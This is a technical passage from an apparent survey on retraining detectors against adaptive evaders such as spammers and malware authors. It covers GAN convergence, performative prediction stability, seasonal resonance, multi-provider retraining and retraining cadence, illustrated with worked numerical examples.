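At equilibrium, θ and ψ are both 0, so the fakes are perfect and the detector ignores position. Near that point, the game behaves like the *xy* game at half speed. In continuous time, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the equilibrium forever. With discrete steps, the pair spirals outwards if both update simultaneously and keeps cycling if they take turns.

When the generator reaches 0, its samples are perfect, but ψ is usually still nonzero because the fakes had been on one side of the real data. This leftover slope pushes the generator past the real data. A penalty of (γ/2)ψ² on the detector removes it. Near equilibrium, θ then changes at rate −ψ/2 and ψ at rate θ/2 − γψ, which are the equations of a pendulum with friction. Any positive γ makes the pair converge, so a penalty on the detector alone is enough, as in the two-tactic game. Convergence is fastest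 at γ = 1, where the pair does not oscillate. At higher values, the generator approaches the data more slowly.

For general networks, the penalty is on the slope of the detector's score at the real data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and some further conditions hold. One condition is that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. This is doubtful for malware or fraud, where a sample has to stay harmful to be useful to the evader.

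Optimistic gradient steps have also worked in GANs. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, prove that these steps converge in games such as *xy*. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence for GANs is experimental. Among GANs trained to generate DNA sequences, the optimistic versions came consistently closer to the true distribution than those trained with ordinary gradient methods. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an optimistic variant of Adam, a popular training method, produced images that scored better on a standard quality measure than those from Adam itself.

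With neural networks, a player's payoff may have many peaks and valleys as a function of its weights, and the methods above can settle on a cycle. For example, suppose we add ε(*x*²/2 − *x*⁴/4) to the detector's payoff in the earlier *xy* example and subtract it from the evaders' payoff. Both gradients still vanish only at (0, 0), but this point is no longer a solution because the detector can gain by moving away from it in either direction. The extra term pushes play outwards near the origin and pulls it back far away. For small ε, continuous play settles on a loop with a radius of about √(4/3) ≈ 1.15.

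Extragradient doesn't help if its steps are short compared with ε. With *s* = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, when play is near the origin, its squared distance from the origin still grows by about 1.1% per round. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, analyse games like this one and prove that many common methods, including extragradient and optimism, can converge with high probability to sets that contain no solution. In one of their examples, a stable solution exists, but runs that start too far from it end up on a cycle around it. A detector whose training against a generator has settled into a regular pattern may therefore be far from a solution, and a more sophisticated optimiser may not help.

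### Payoffs that change with the seasons

So far the payoffs have been fixed, but scams are seasonal and mail volumes vary over the week. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* shows that continuous regularised learning remains recurrent if the payoffs repeat periodically and the equilibrium stays the same. In two-player games, the average payoffs also converge to the average value of the games over one period, even when the average strategies do not converge to the equilibrium.

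Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* that extragradient with small enough steps still converges exponentially under such changes, whereas optimism can diverge whatever its step size. Their counterexample is essentially the game *xy* with payoffs that change sign every round. Extragradient takes both of its gradients from the current round's game, so each round still multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − *s*² + *s*⁴. Optimism also uses the previous round's gradient, which now has the wrong sign. With *s* = 0.1, its distance grows about 4.4-fold in 100 rounds, compared with 1.64-fold for plain simultaneous steps.

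Optimism can fail even when payoffs change without fully reversing every round. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, payoffs rotated among three tables with only positive entries. With steps of 0.01, extragradient converged and optimism diverged. If the payoffs instead settle down over time, extragradient converges, and optimism also converges if the remaining changes add up to a finite total.

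Seasonal changes can also move the equilibrium itself. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025), in *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium*, compare this to pushing a pendulum. Gradient learning circles the equilibrium at a natural frequency. If the equilibrium moves back and forth at the same frequency, each push adds to the swing, so play diverges and its average doesn't converge either. At other frequencies, the path is complicated but its average converges, at least in their simplest model. They prove that if the strength of the interaction also varies, the average generally fails to converge when learning completes any whole number of circuits per period.

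In the running example, a detector that retrains weekly with a step size of about 0.12 completes a circuit in 52 weeks, the same period as a yearly scam season. If the season moves the detector's equilibrium probability by 0.02 either way, each year adds about 0.06 to the distance from equilibrium. After five years, that distance would be about 0.3, large enough to drive the evaders' share of A to zero. In this model, the operator could avoid the resonance by changing the step size. However, the resonance would be hard to recognise from the catch rate alone, because ordinary cycling also makes the rate rise and fall.

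## Evaders whose response is gradual: retraining towards a stable point

A best-responding evader can switch tactics completely after a tiny change in the detector, which is one reason retraining never settles in the two-tactic game. Other evaders respond gradually. If a filter penalises a word slightly more, spammers may use it slightly less. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Performative Prediction* that when such responses are weak enough, retraining on only the newest samples makes the deployed model converge.

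Their framework covers any model whose predictions change the data it later has to predict. A distribution map D gives, for each model θ, the distribution of samples D(θ) that results from deploying it. D(θ) depends only on the current model, and as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Retraining picks θₜ₊₁ to minimise the average loss on D(θₜ). A stable point is a model θ that already minimises the average loss on D(θ), so retraining leaves it unchanged.

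### A filter with one adjustable number

Suppose a filter has a single parameter θ, its penalty for one suspicious word. Let *z* be the number of times the word appears in a spam message, minus its average in legitimate mail. Retraining sets the penalty to the average of *z*, which minimises the squared loss (*z* − θ)². Spammers use the word less as the penalty rises, so the average of *z* is *a* − *b*θ, and

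θₜ₊₁ = *a* − *b*θₜ.

The stable point is θ\* = *a*/(1 + *b*). Subtracting it from both sides gives

θₜ₊₁ − θ\* = −*b*(θₜ − θ\*),

so each retraining multiplies the error by −*b*. In the table, *a* = 1 + *b*, which puts the stable point at 1.

| Retrainings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty, *b* = 0.8** | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| **Penalty, *b* = 1.2** | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.28 | 1.86 | −0.04 | 2.24 |

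With *b* = 0.8, the swings die out, and the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 21 retrainings. With *b* = 1.2, the swings grow. If the provider keeps the penalty between 0 and 2, the penalty ends up alternating between those limits, much like the detector that alternates between tactics A and B.

The errors alternate in sign because evasion counteracts the model. A penalty that is too high makes spammers drop the word, so the next penalty is too low, and spammers bring the word back. Other feedback reinforces the model's predictions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The multiplier is then positive, so the errors keep the same sign.

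In real samples, random errors in each round's average keep the penalty moving around the stable point, and the swings amplify these errors. With *b* = 0.8, the penalty's standard deviation is about 1.67 times that of the errors. High and low penalties still tend to alternate, so a contest that would converge without noise can look like a cycle, as in Galla's simulations.

### Why weak responses make retraining converge

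The general result depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that samples must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the model. The gradient grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum.
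- Joint smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient can change. It changes by at most β per unit of movement in either the model or the sample.

Retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. To prove this, take two models, θ and θ′, and let *g* and *g*′ be the models that retraining produces from them. For simplicity, assume neither *g* nor *g*′ is at the edge of the permitted range.

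1. Since *g*′ minimises the loss on D(θ′), the average gradient there is zero.
2. Replacing D(θ′) with D(θ) moves the samples by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, so the gradient at *g*′ is now at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.
3. On D(θ), the minimum is at *g*, and the gradient at *g*′ must be at least γ‖*g* − *g*′‖.
4. Therefore, ‖*g* − *g*′‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two models shrinks the distance between them to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Retraining is then a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and repeated retraining approaches that point from any starting model. After *t* rounds, the model's distance from the fixed point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times its initial distance.

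In the one-number example, ε = *b* and γ = β = 2, so the condition is *b* < 1, which is exactly when the swings die out. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the general rate is tight, meaning that under these assumptions no analysis can guarantee faster convergence for retraining on the newest samples.

### What happens without the assumptions

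Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. High sensitivity can make the model diverge, as in the example with *b* = 1.2. A loss with a sharp kink can make retraining jump between two distant models.

The most relevant problem here is a loss that lacks curvature. Suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data point *y* moves to εθ. After any positive θ, the best reply is −1, and after any negative θ it is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is. The two-tactic game has the same defect because the catch rate is linear in *p*. Even if evaders shifted their mix only slightly in response to each model, the detector would jump between concentrating entirely on A and entirely on B.

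The condition ε < γ/β is sufficient but not always necessary, because it doesn't account for the direction of the response. Suppose the provider moves the penalty only halfway to its retrained value. With *b* = 1.2, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.1, shrinking it by 90%. If the response instead reinforced the model with the same strength, the multiplier would be 1.1 and the penalty would still diverge. For small gradient steps, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only when ε < γ/(β + γ), or 0.5 in this example. They leave open whether this stricter limit is fundamental or an artefact of their proof. It isn't necessary in the example, where small enough steps converge whenever the response is weaker than 1, whether it opposes the model or reinforces it.

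### Which evaders respond gradually

Evaders satisfy the sensitivity condition if each further change to a message hurts them more than the last. Suppose a sender wants a low score θ·x and faces a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changing the features from x to x′. The sender's best choice is x′ = x − εθ. Changing the model from θ to θ′ then moves each message by ε‖θ − θ′‖, so ε is also the sensitivity of the whole population. A smaller penalty for the same change means a larger ε, which makes retraining less stable.

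Perdomo and colleagues tested this response on credit records of 18,357 people, with simulated applicants who adjusted three of their ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when ε was large. Small gradient steps also converged for small ε, although every ε tested was above the theoretical limit. These results support the mathematics but don't show how real evaders behave, because the simulated applicants followed the assumed formula.

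Evaders who make all-or-nothing changes can violate the condition. Suppose spammers drop the word once the penalty reaches 0.5 and otherwise use it once per message. Retraining after a penalty below 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and retraining after a penalty of 0.5 or more gives 0, so the filter alternates between 0 and 1 forever and no stable point exists. In the linear model that Balcan and colleagues studied, the evader similarly reverses its whole shift when a weight changes sign, however small the weight is.

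A population of evaders can respond gradually even when each individual's choice is abrupt. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above a threshold, and spammers lower a message's score by up to 0.5 if that will get it through. A small change in the threshold then changes the decisions of only those spammers whose original scores are almost exactly 0.5 above it. If original scores are spread evenly over a range of width 10, the sensitivity is only about 0.1. But if all the spammers start from the same template, they can all change their behaviour at once. The population's response therefore depends on how varied the evaders are, as well as on their individual costs.

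### A stable model may not be the best one

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that results from deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data its own deployment produces. In games against evaders, the performatively optimal model is the one a Stackelberg leader would choose.

The earlier example of the loose and strict filters shows how the two differ. The loose filter is stable because it has a lower loss than the strict filter on the mail spammers send in response to it. The strict filter is not stable, because once the spammers have gone, the loose filter has the lower loss on the mail that remains. Yet the strict filter's weekly loss is half the loose filter's.

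The stable point and the best choice can also differ when responses are gradual. Let *X* be 1 if a message contains a word and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the probability that the message is spam is 0.5 + 0.3*X* − 0.5θ*X*, and the filter predicts 0.5 + θ*X*. This is a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, with the feedback reversed to represent evasion. At the stable point, θ = 0.3 − 0.5θ, so θ = 0.2 and the average squared error is 0.210. The best choice is θ = 0.15, with an error of 0.205. Relying on the word slightly less leaves it more informative, because fewer spammers abandon it. But a provider that retrained from θ = 0.15 would ignore the filter's effect on spammers and raise θ to 0.225.

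The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as a sample moves. A stable model is therefore a reasonable substitute for an optimal one when evaders respond weakly and the loss is strongly curved. In the one-number example, the stable and optimal models are the same. Without such conditions, a stable model can perform badly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites constructed cases in which stable models have the highest loss of any model.

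Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The provider can deploy a model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To verify that a model is optimal, the provider would have to know how evaders would respond to every alternative.

### Averaging two snapshots

Khorsandi and colleagues retrain on a weighted combination of the datasets, or snapshots, collected after earlier deployments. The simplest version weights the latest two equally. Consecutive training sets then share a snapshot, so they differ less.

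In the one-number example, the rule becomes θₜ₊₁ = *a* − *b*(θₜ + θₜ₋₁)/2. Because the errors alternate in sign, they partly cancel. The swings now die out whenever *b* is below 2, and with *b* = 1.2 the error shrinks by about 23% per round on average. For feedback that reinforces the model, the errors don't cancel and the limit stays at 1.

The general guarantee improves much less because it has to cover both kinds of feedback. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging two snapshots raises the threshold from 1 to 2/√3 (about 1.155). This threshold applies to √ε × *M*/γ, not εβ/γ, where *M* is the largest possible gradient. They measure sensitivity with the chi-squared divergence, which compares the probabilities of each sample under two distributions, and they measure curvature with respect to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The comparison with the old threshold also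 requires the distribution of features to stay close to the original one.

That framework is awkward for evasion because the chi-squared divergence is infinite if a new model leads evaders to produce samples that were previously impossible, such as a misspelling nobody had used. Under the earth mover's distance, Khorsandi and colleagues prove only that no weighting of older snapshots can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than (εβ/(2γ))ᵗ, so the possible gain from using them is at most a factor of two per round.

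Older snapshots also helped in their credit-scoring simulation, in which rejected applicants tried again with new features. Using two snapshots instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that followed each deployment. Longer windows reduced this change further, with diminishing returns. Memory use and training time grew in proportion to window length.

### Stability without assumptions about the response

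Farina and Perdomo place no restriction on how the data respond. They look for a stable mixture, a random choice among models that does at least as well as any single model would on the data that arise in response to the mixture. They prove that if the detector uses a deterministic learning rule with external regret *R* over *T* rounds, a uniform mixture of its *T* models is stable to within *R*/*T*, on average over the samples.

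In the proof, the detector fixes θₜ before receiving that round's sample from D(θₜ), so the differences between sampled losses and their averages are zero in expectation. This leaves only the regret, and its bound holds no matter how the sample depends on the model.

Retraining on all past samples, known as follow the leader, qualifies if the loss is strongly convex and its gradients are bounded by *G*. Its regret is then at most *G*²(ln *T* + 1)/(2γ). The same rule had a regret of 0.21 per round in the two-tactic game because the payoffs there are linear, and so not strongly convex. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, small gradient steps still achieve stability to within order 1/√*T*.

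Against the all-or-nothing spammers, a filter that starts with no penalty and averages all its past samples uses penalties of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on towards 0.5. The spammers keep dropping the word and bringing it back, but the penalty changes less and less. The filter's squared loss approaches 0.25 per round, compared with 1 for a filter that retrains only on the newest samples. After 100 rounds, the mixture is stable to within about 0.06.

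Allowing mixtures also avoids a computational obstacle. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding a single stable model is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. The same is true of computing equilibria in general-sum games, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for either problem.

A stable mixture has the same limitation as external regret. For example, using the loose filter every week counts as a stable mixture. The definition also assumes that evaders respond to the particular model drawn, so it fits a provider better if it draws a model each week and gives spammers time to adapt than if it secretly draws a model for every message.

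### Evaders who don't all react

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) study populations in which a share α of the data doesn't respond to the model, although it may change for other reasons. This reduces the convergence factor from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If *b* = 1.2 but a quarter of spammers never adapt, each retraining multiplies the error by −0.9, so the swings shrink towards zero.

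The stable point may move, for example because some scams are seasonal. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss, relative to the stable point, by a constant times the initial error plus the total distance that point moves. The constant grows as the convergence factor approaches 1.

The filter's error also depends on the pattern of the stable point's movement. With a multiplier of −0.9, if the stable point moves by 0.1 in the same direction every round, the filter stays only about 0.05 away from it. If the stable point moves back and forth by 0.1 in alternate rounds, the error can build up to 1. The outside changes then reinforce the filter's own swings, as in the resonance that Fujimoto and colleagues found.

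### What retraining comes to rely on

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, splits the average outcome for each kind of item into a part that doesn't depend on the model, the stable signal, and a part proportional to the model's prediction. For evasion, we can write the average as *s*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)*f*(*x*), where *x* is the kind of message and *f*(*x*) is the filter's score. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty of δ*f*(*x*)² gives

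*f*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = [*s*(*x*) − *b*(*x*)*f*ₜ(*x*)]/(1 + δ).

The score converges to *s*(*x*)/(1 + δ + *b*(*x*)) if *b*(*x*) is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore stabilises retraining even when evaders respond strongly. If *b* is the same for all messages, the penalty shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged.

If *b* varies, the retrained filter relies less on signals that evaders can easily remove. Suppose two kinds of message have the same stable signal *s*, and δ = 1. The score settles at 0.5*s* for the first kind, which spammers can't disguise, and at about 0.29*s* for the second, where *b* = 1.5. This resembles the earlier finding that robust features make retraining stable, but here the filter reduces its reliance on weak signals without a model of the evader.

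Hardt also shows how to find the stable point without waiting for convergence. In the one-number example with *b* = 1.2, the first three penalties are 0.5, 1.6 and 0.28. The changes between them are 1.1 and −1.32, so the multiplier is −1.32/1.1 = −1.2. The stable point is (1.6 + 1.2 × 0.5)/(1 + 1.2) = 1. Three models are enough, even though the swings are growing. The calculation works only if the averages are nearly noise-free and the evaders' response stays the same from round to round.

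Hardt's theory lets a model change how common each kind of message is, but it doesn't cover messages that were previously impossible. So it is a better description of spammers who shift between familiar wordings than of those who invent new ones.

### When several detectors share the same evaders

Convergence becomes harder when several providers retrain against the same spammers. Suppose each provider has its own penalty θⱼ, and spammers respond to the sum of the penalties, so the average of *z* is 1 − 0.8 × Σ(θⱼ − 1). A single provider has a multiplier of −0.8, so it converges. Two providers that start with the same penalty and retrain together have a multiplier of −1.6, so their swings grow. If spammers responded to the average penalty instead, adding a provider would make no difference.

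Farina and Perdomo describe a general condition that Narang and colleagues proved in 2023. Each provider *i* has its own factor εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ, which measures the response to all the providers' models together. Retraining converges when the square root of the sum of the squared factors is below 1. In this example, this square root is 0.8 with one provider and 1.6 with two, so the condition correctly distinguishes the two cases.

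In a linear example, growing swings keep growing without limit. Nonlinear learning rules can produce chaos instead. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2023) show that a system can shift from stability to chaos when its predictors learn too fast and destabilise one another.

A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose each provider multiplies its penalty by e^(average of *z* − θ), which keeps the penalty positive. All the providers start with the same penalty:

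- One provider settles at 1.
- Two providers end up repeating penalties of about 1.90, 0.18, 1.52 and 0.39.
- Three providers can follow chaotic paths. Their rule has a cycle of three rounds, which, by a theorem that Li and Yorke published in 1975, implies chaos in a formal sense. Starting penalties of 0.50 and 0.51 lead to 0.18 and 0.38 after eight rounds.

Smaller steps restore convergence. If the three providers halve the exponent, their penalties settle at 1.

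Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for mixtures to any number of providers. If each provider uses a rule with vanishing regret, a random draw from their joint history is approximately stable, meaning no provider could do better on the same data by switching to one fixed model. The providers' current models may still keep changing.

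## Retraining cadence: what updating faster or slower changes

So far, the timing of updates has mostly been fixed at one retraining per round. A real provider chooses how often to retrain, which affects how long its detector keeps targeting a tactic that evaders have already dropped.

### What an outdated detector misses

In the two-tactic game, suppose the detector always concentrates on the tactic in its newest labelled samples, and evaders alternate between A and B, spending equal time on each. An up-to-date detector catches 0.9 of A and 0.6 of B, an average of 0.75. An outdated one catches 0.2 of one tactic and 0.3 of the other, an average of 0.25.

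Suppose also that evaders switch tactics every 10 days whatever the detector does, that labels take 3 days to arrive, and that switches fall at random points in the retraining schedule. After each switch, the detector stays outdated for the 3 days before the first labels for the new tactic arrive, plus the wait until the provider next retrains, which averages half the retraining interval.

| Retraining | Days outdated after a switch | Share of time outdated | Average catch rate |
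|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 | 65% | 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.425 |
| Every 4.8 days | 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 | 54% | 0.48 |
| Daily | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 35% | 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575 |
| Continuous | 3 | 30% | 0.60 |

In general, if labels take *d* days, the detector retrains every *k* days and the evader switches every *S* days, the catch rate is 0.75 − 0.5(*d* + *k*/2)/*S*, provided that *d* + *k* is at most *S*.

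The equilibrium mixture has a catch rate of 0.48 and never needs retraining. Weekly retraining has a lower catch rate than that, and daily retraining has a higher one. But if evaders switched every 5 days, even daily retraining would have a catch rate of only 0.40.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that evaders switch at a fixed period. If evaders alternate regardless of what the detector does, a model fixed on A would have an average catch rate of 0.6, the same as continuous retraining. Real evaders would notice that the model was fixed and stay on B, which would cut its catch rate to 0.3. Only the mixture has a catch rate, 0.48, that stays the same whatever evaders do.

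Faster retraining may also make evaders switch sooner. Suppose they switch an average of 3.5 days after the detector catches up, and the average waits stay as in the table. With weekly retraining, the detector is up to date for 3.5 days and outdated for 6.5, so its catch rate is still 0.425. With daily retraining, it is up to date half the time, and its catch rate is 0.50 instead of 0.575.

### The slower side becomes the leader

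If the detector updates quickly enough, evaders have a reason to stop switching. When it is outdated less than 30% of the time, it catches more than 60% of what alternating evaders send. They would do better to stay on B, because a detector that concentrates on B catches exactly 60%. The first section gave the same result for evaders who have to commit to a tactic first.

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue generally that relative update speed determines who leads. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing messages that pass it. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers adapt once a week, they face the retrained filter for most of the week, so they should choose the messages that do best after the filter has reacted.

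The model divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates τ times. A detector is "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the evaders and "reactive" if it updates faster. Biggio and colleagues use these two words in a different sense. The evaders' average regret must approach zero as they keep learning, but they don't have to find best responses immediately.

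A proactive detector can't calculate how evaders will respond, so it learns by experiment:

1. It shifts its current weights slightly in a random direction and deploys the result.
2. The evaders adapt over the rest of the epoch.
3. The detector measures its loss and moves its weights away from the tested direction, by an amount proportional to that loss.

On average, these moves follow the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the loss after evaders have responded. If that loss is convex and the epochs are long enough, the detector's total excess loss over *T* epochs, relative to the best model for a leader, is of order √*d* × *T*^(3/4), where *d* is the number of weights. The average excess per epoch therefore shrinks as *T*^(−1/4), and halving this bound takes 16 times as many epochs, which is slow for a provider whose epochs last a month.

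Zrnic and colleagues prove that epochs can stay the same length instead of getting longer if evaders take gradient steps on a suitably curved objective and start each epoch where they ended the last. If evaders started over each epoch, the extra regret would grow in proportion to the number of epochs.

A reactive detector has an easier task, because it only has to fit the evaders' current behaviour before they next move. Evaders have to find the tactic that does best after the detector retrains. If they learn to find it, and the epochs are long enough, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which evaders lead. The theorem assumes unique best responses, so it doesn't strictly cover the two-tactic game, where both models are equally good against the equilibrium mix.

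### When both sides prefer the evaders to lead

In a linear example from the same paper, the detector predicts a numerical score from a feature, and every sender can shift the feature by up to *B* to raise the prediction. The results below use a true coefficient of 1 and *B* = 2, and exclude the loss from unavoidable noise.

| | Detector leads | Evaders lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaders' shift** | 2 | 1 |
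| **Detector's weight on the feature** | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Detector's loss** | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| **Increase in evaders' scores** | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Evaders who move first limit how far they shift the feature, because a larger shift would make the detector rely on it less. Both sides gain from this restraint. The example depends on the detector having no adjustable baseline. If it had one, it could subtract the shift, which is the same for every sender, and the order of play would no longer matter.

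The second example, which is closer to detection, uses a logistic regression detector, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. Only malicious senders shift their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is ever worse off when the evaders lead.

In their simulations, the two classes had means of −2 and 2, and play ran for 50,000 epochs of 200 updates each. With a shift budget of 2, both sides did clearly better with the evaders leading when legitimate senders made up 10% or 50% of the population. When legitimate senders made up 90%, or when the budget was 1, the two equilibria coincided. Replacing the budget with a penalty on shifts gave similar results, and the gap shrank as the penalty grew. Reacting to evaders therefore helped when they were numerous and could change their messages a lot.

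The evaders' preference also depends on an odd payoff, which is the increase in score that their shift produces rather than their final score. Suppose malicious messages average −2 on a feature and evaders raise this to −1. If the feature has a weight of 1, they gain 1 and end up with an average score of −1. If it has a weight of 3, they gain 3 but end up at −3, so the detector rates them as more likely to be malicious. These evaders prefer the weight of 3, but spammers who want to reach inboxes would not.

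The detector's advantage disappears if the evader is purely hostile, meaning that its payoff is the detector's loss:

- Against any fixed model, a hostile evader makes the same shift as before, because the detector's loss rises with the malicious messages' scores. The best model for a detector that leads is therefore also the same.
- The proof by Zrnic and colleagues shows that this model is itself a best response to the shift it provokes.
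- Neither side can gain by deviating, so the pair is an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game with such an equilibrium, both orders of play give the same payoff.

Reactive and proactive detectors would thus do equally well in this game. In zero-sum games, moving second helps only when no equilibrium exists, as in the two-tactic game when neither side randomises.

Evaders can also choose how fast they update. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides prefer to lead, each may slow down to become the leader, and they might never interact. In the two-tactic game with pure choices, both sides prefer to follow, so each has a reason to speed up.

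### A limited number of updates

Testing and deploying a new model takes work, so a provider may have to limit how often it does so. Suppose the detector runs Hedge but draws a new model only once every *k* rounds. It then makes *T*/*k* updates, each based on losses up to *k* times as large, so its regret bound is

*k* × √((*T*/(2*k*)) ln *N*) = √*k* × √((*T*/2) ln *N*).

With two models and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 59 if the detector updates every round, 156 if it updates every seven rounds and 589 if it updates every hundred. A better algorithm can't avoid the growth with √*k*, because evaders who know the schedule can stick to one tactic throughout each block, which makes the block equivalent to a single large round. (Longer blocks reduced policy regret because they gave evaders time to react, but here they only delay the detector.)

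A detector that can choose when to update needs far fewer updates for the same guarantee. Altschuler and Talwar (2018) note in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* that several known algorithms keep both the expected regret and the expected number of switches on the order of √(*T* log *N*). Hedge can do this with a small change. After each round, the detector keeps its current model with probability e^(−η × that model's loss) and otherwise draws a new one using the updated weights.

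In each round, the detector has the same chance of using each model as under ordinary Hedge, so the expected regret is still at most 59. But it draws a new model at most η*T* times on average, or about 235 times in 10,000 rounds. A fixed schedule with 235 updates would hold each model for about 43 rounds and have a regret bound of 384. The flexible version still has to score every model in every round, so it reduces deployments but not labelling.

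Altschuler and Talwar also study a strict budget, in which the detector can switch models without penalty up to a set number of times. They determine the best possible regret for every budget up to *T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, both when the detector sees every model's loss and when it sees only the deployed model's loss.

The comparison between schedules in this example assumes that evaders don't probe the deployed model. Both schedules keep a model in use for about 40 rounds on average, long enough for evaders who do probe to find the tactic it handles worst. As the first section showed, an equilibrium mixture catches only 24% if evaders can identify each model drawn and respond to it. Cutting the number of deployments is therefore riskier against evaders who test the filter than against those who don't.

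### Deploying after every sample or waiting for more

Performative prediction assumes that the data respond fully to each model as soon as the provider deploys it. Under this assumption, waiting longer to retrain leads to no further adaptation by evaders, but it lets the provider collect more samples from a fixed distribution.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules. Greedy deployment updates the detector with one gradient step after each sample and deploys the result immediately. Lazy deployment takes many steps, using samples collected while the same model is deployed, before deploying again. The number of steps between deployments grows as *k*^α, where *k* counts deployments and the designer chooses α.

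Both schedules converge to the stable point if the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, the same limit as for full retraining. To bring the expected squared distance from the stable point below δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ samples and 1/δ deployments. Lazy deployment needs about 1/δ^((α+1)/α) samples and 1/δ^(1/α) deployments. For δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Schedule | Samples | Deployments |
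|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 100 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 316 | 3 |

Perdomo and colleagues proved that small gradient steps converge when ε is below γ/(β + γ), but left open whether the limit had to be that strict. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that suitably sized gradient steps converge whenever ε is below γ/β, and that above this limit, in some cases, no choice of step sizes works.

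The better schedule depends on how strongly the data respond to the deployed model. Greedy deployment approaches the stable point at a rate proportional to γ − εβ, which is close to zero when the response is almost too strong for convergence. Lazy deployment is less sensitive to this because it learns from a fixed distribution between deployments. In simulations that estimated the mean of a normal distribution, greedy deployment did better when the response was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong.

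In those simulations, a higher estimate raised the true average, so the response reinforced the model. Evasion usually counteracts the model instead, which can reverse the ranking. In the earlier filter with one adjustable penalty, full retraining diverges when the response strength is *b* = 1.2. Lazy deployment with long waits also diverges because it comes close to full retraining, whereas small greedy steps converge.

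A second simulation, which reused the simulated loan applicants of Perdomo and colleagues, is closer to evasion. Greedy deployment did better when ε was 0.001, and lazy deployment did much better when ε was 100. The theory gives no step size for greedy deployment at 100, which is far above the limit for guaranteed convergence. The researchers therefore chose one partly by trial, and the result may depend on their choice.

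### Retraining schedules tested on recorded malware

A provider can also retrain only when the statistical properties of the data seem to have changed, which Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) call concept drift. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, they compared this approach with fixed schedules in 400 experiments on Android malware from 2005 to 2020.

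They took the five largest malware families in a public collection, put each family's samples in date order and divided them into batches of 50. Each classifier had to tell one family from another. In 80 experiments, they trained it once on the first batch. In another 80, they retrained it on every batch. In the remaining 240, they retrained it only when one of three automatic tests indicated a change:

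- **Outlier test.** A one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where most samples in a batch lie, measures the ratio of outliers to other samples. A large enough change in this ratio triggers retraining.
- **Clustering test.** An algorithm groups the samples from each pair of neighbouring batches. Retraining follows if the groups become noticeably more or less distinct from one pair to the next.
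- **Two-sample test.** A statistical test estimates whether a batch and the one before it come from the same distribution.

The table gives the average accuracy of the small neural network, which was the most accurate of the four classifier types when retrained on every batch.

| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | All |
| Every batch | 0.967 | None |
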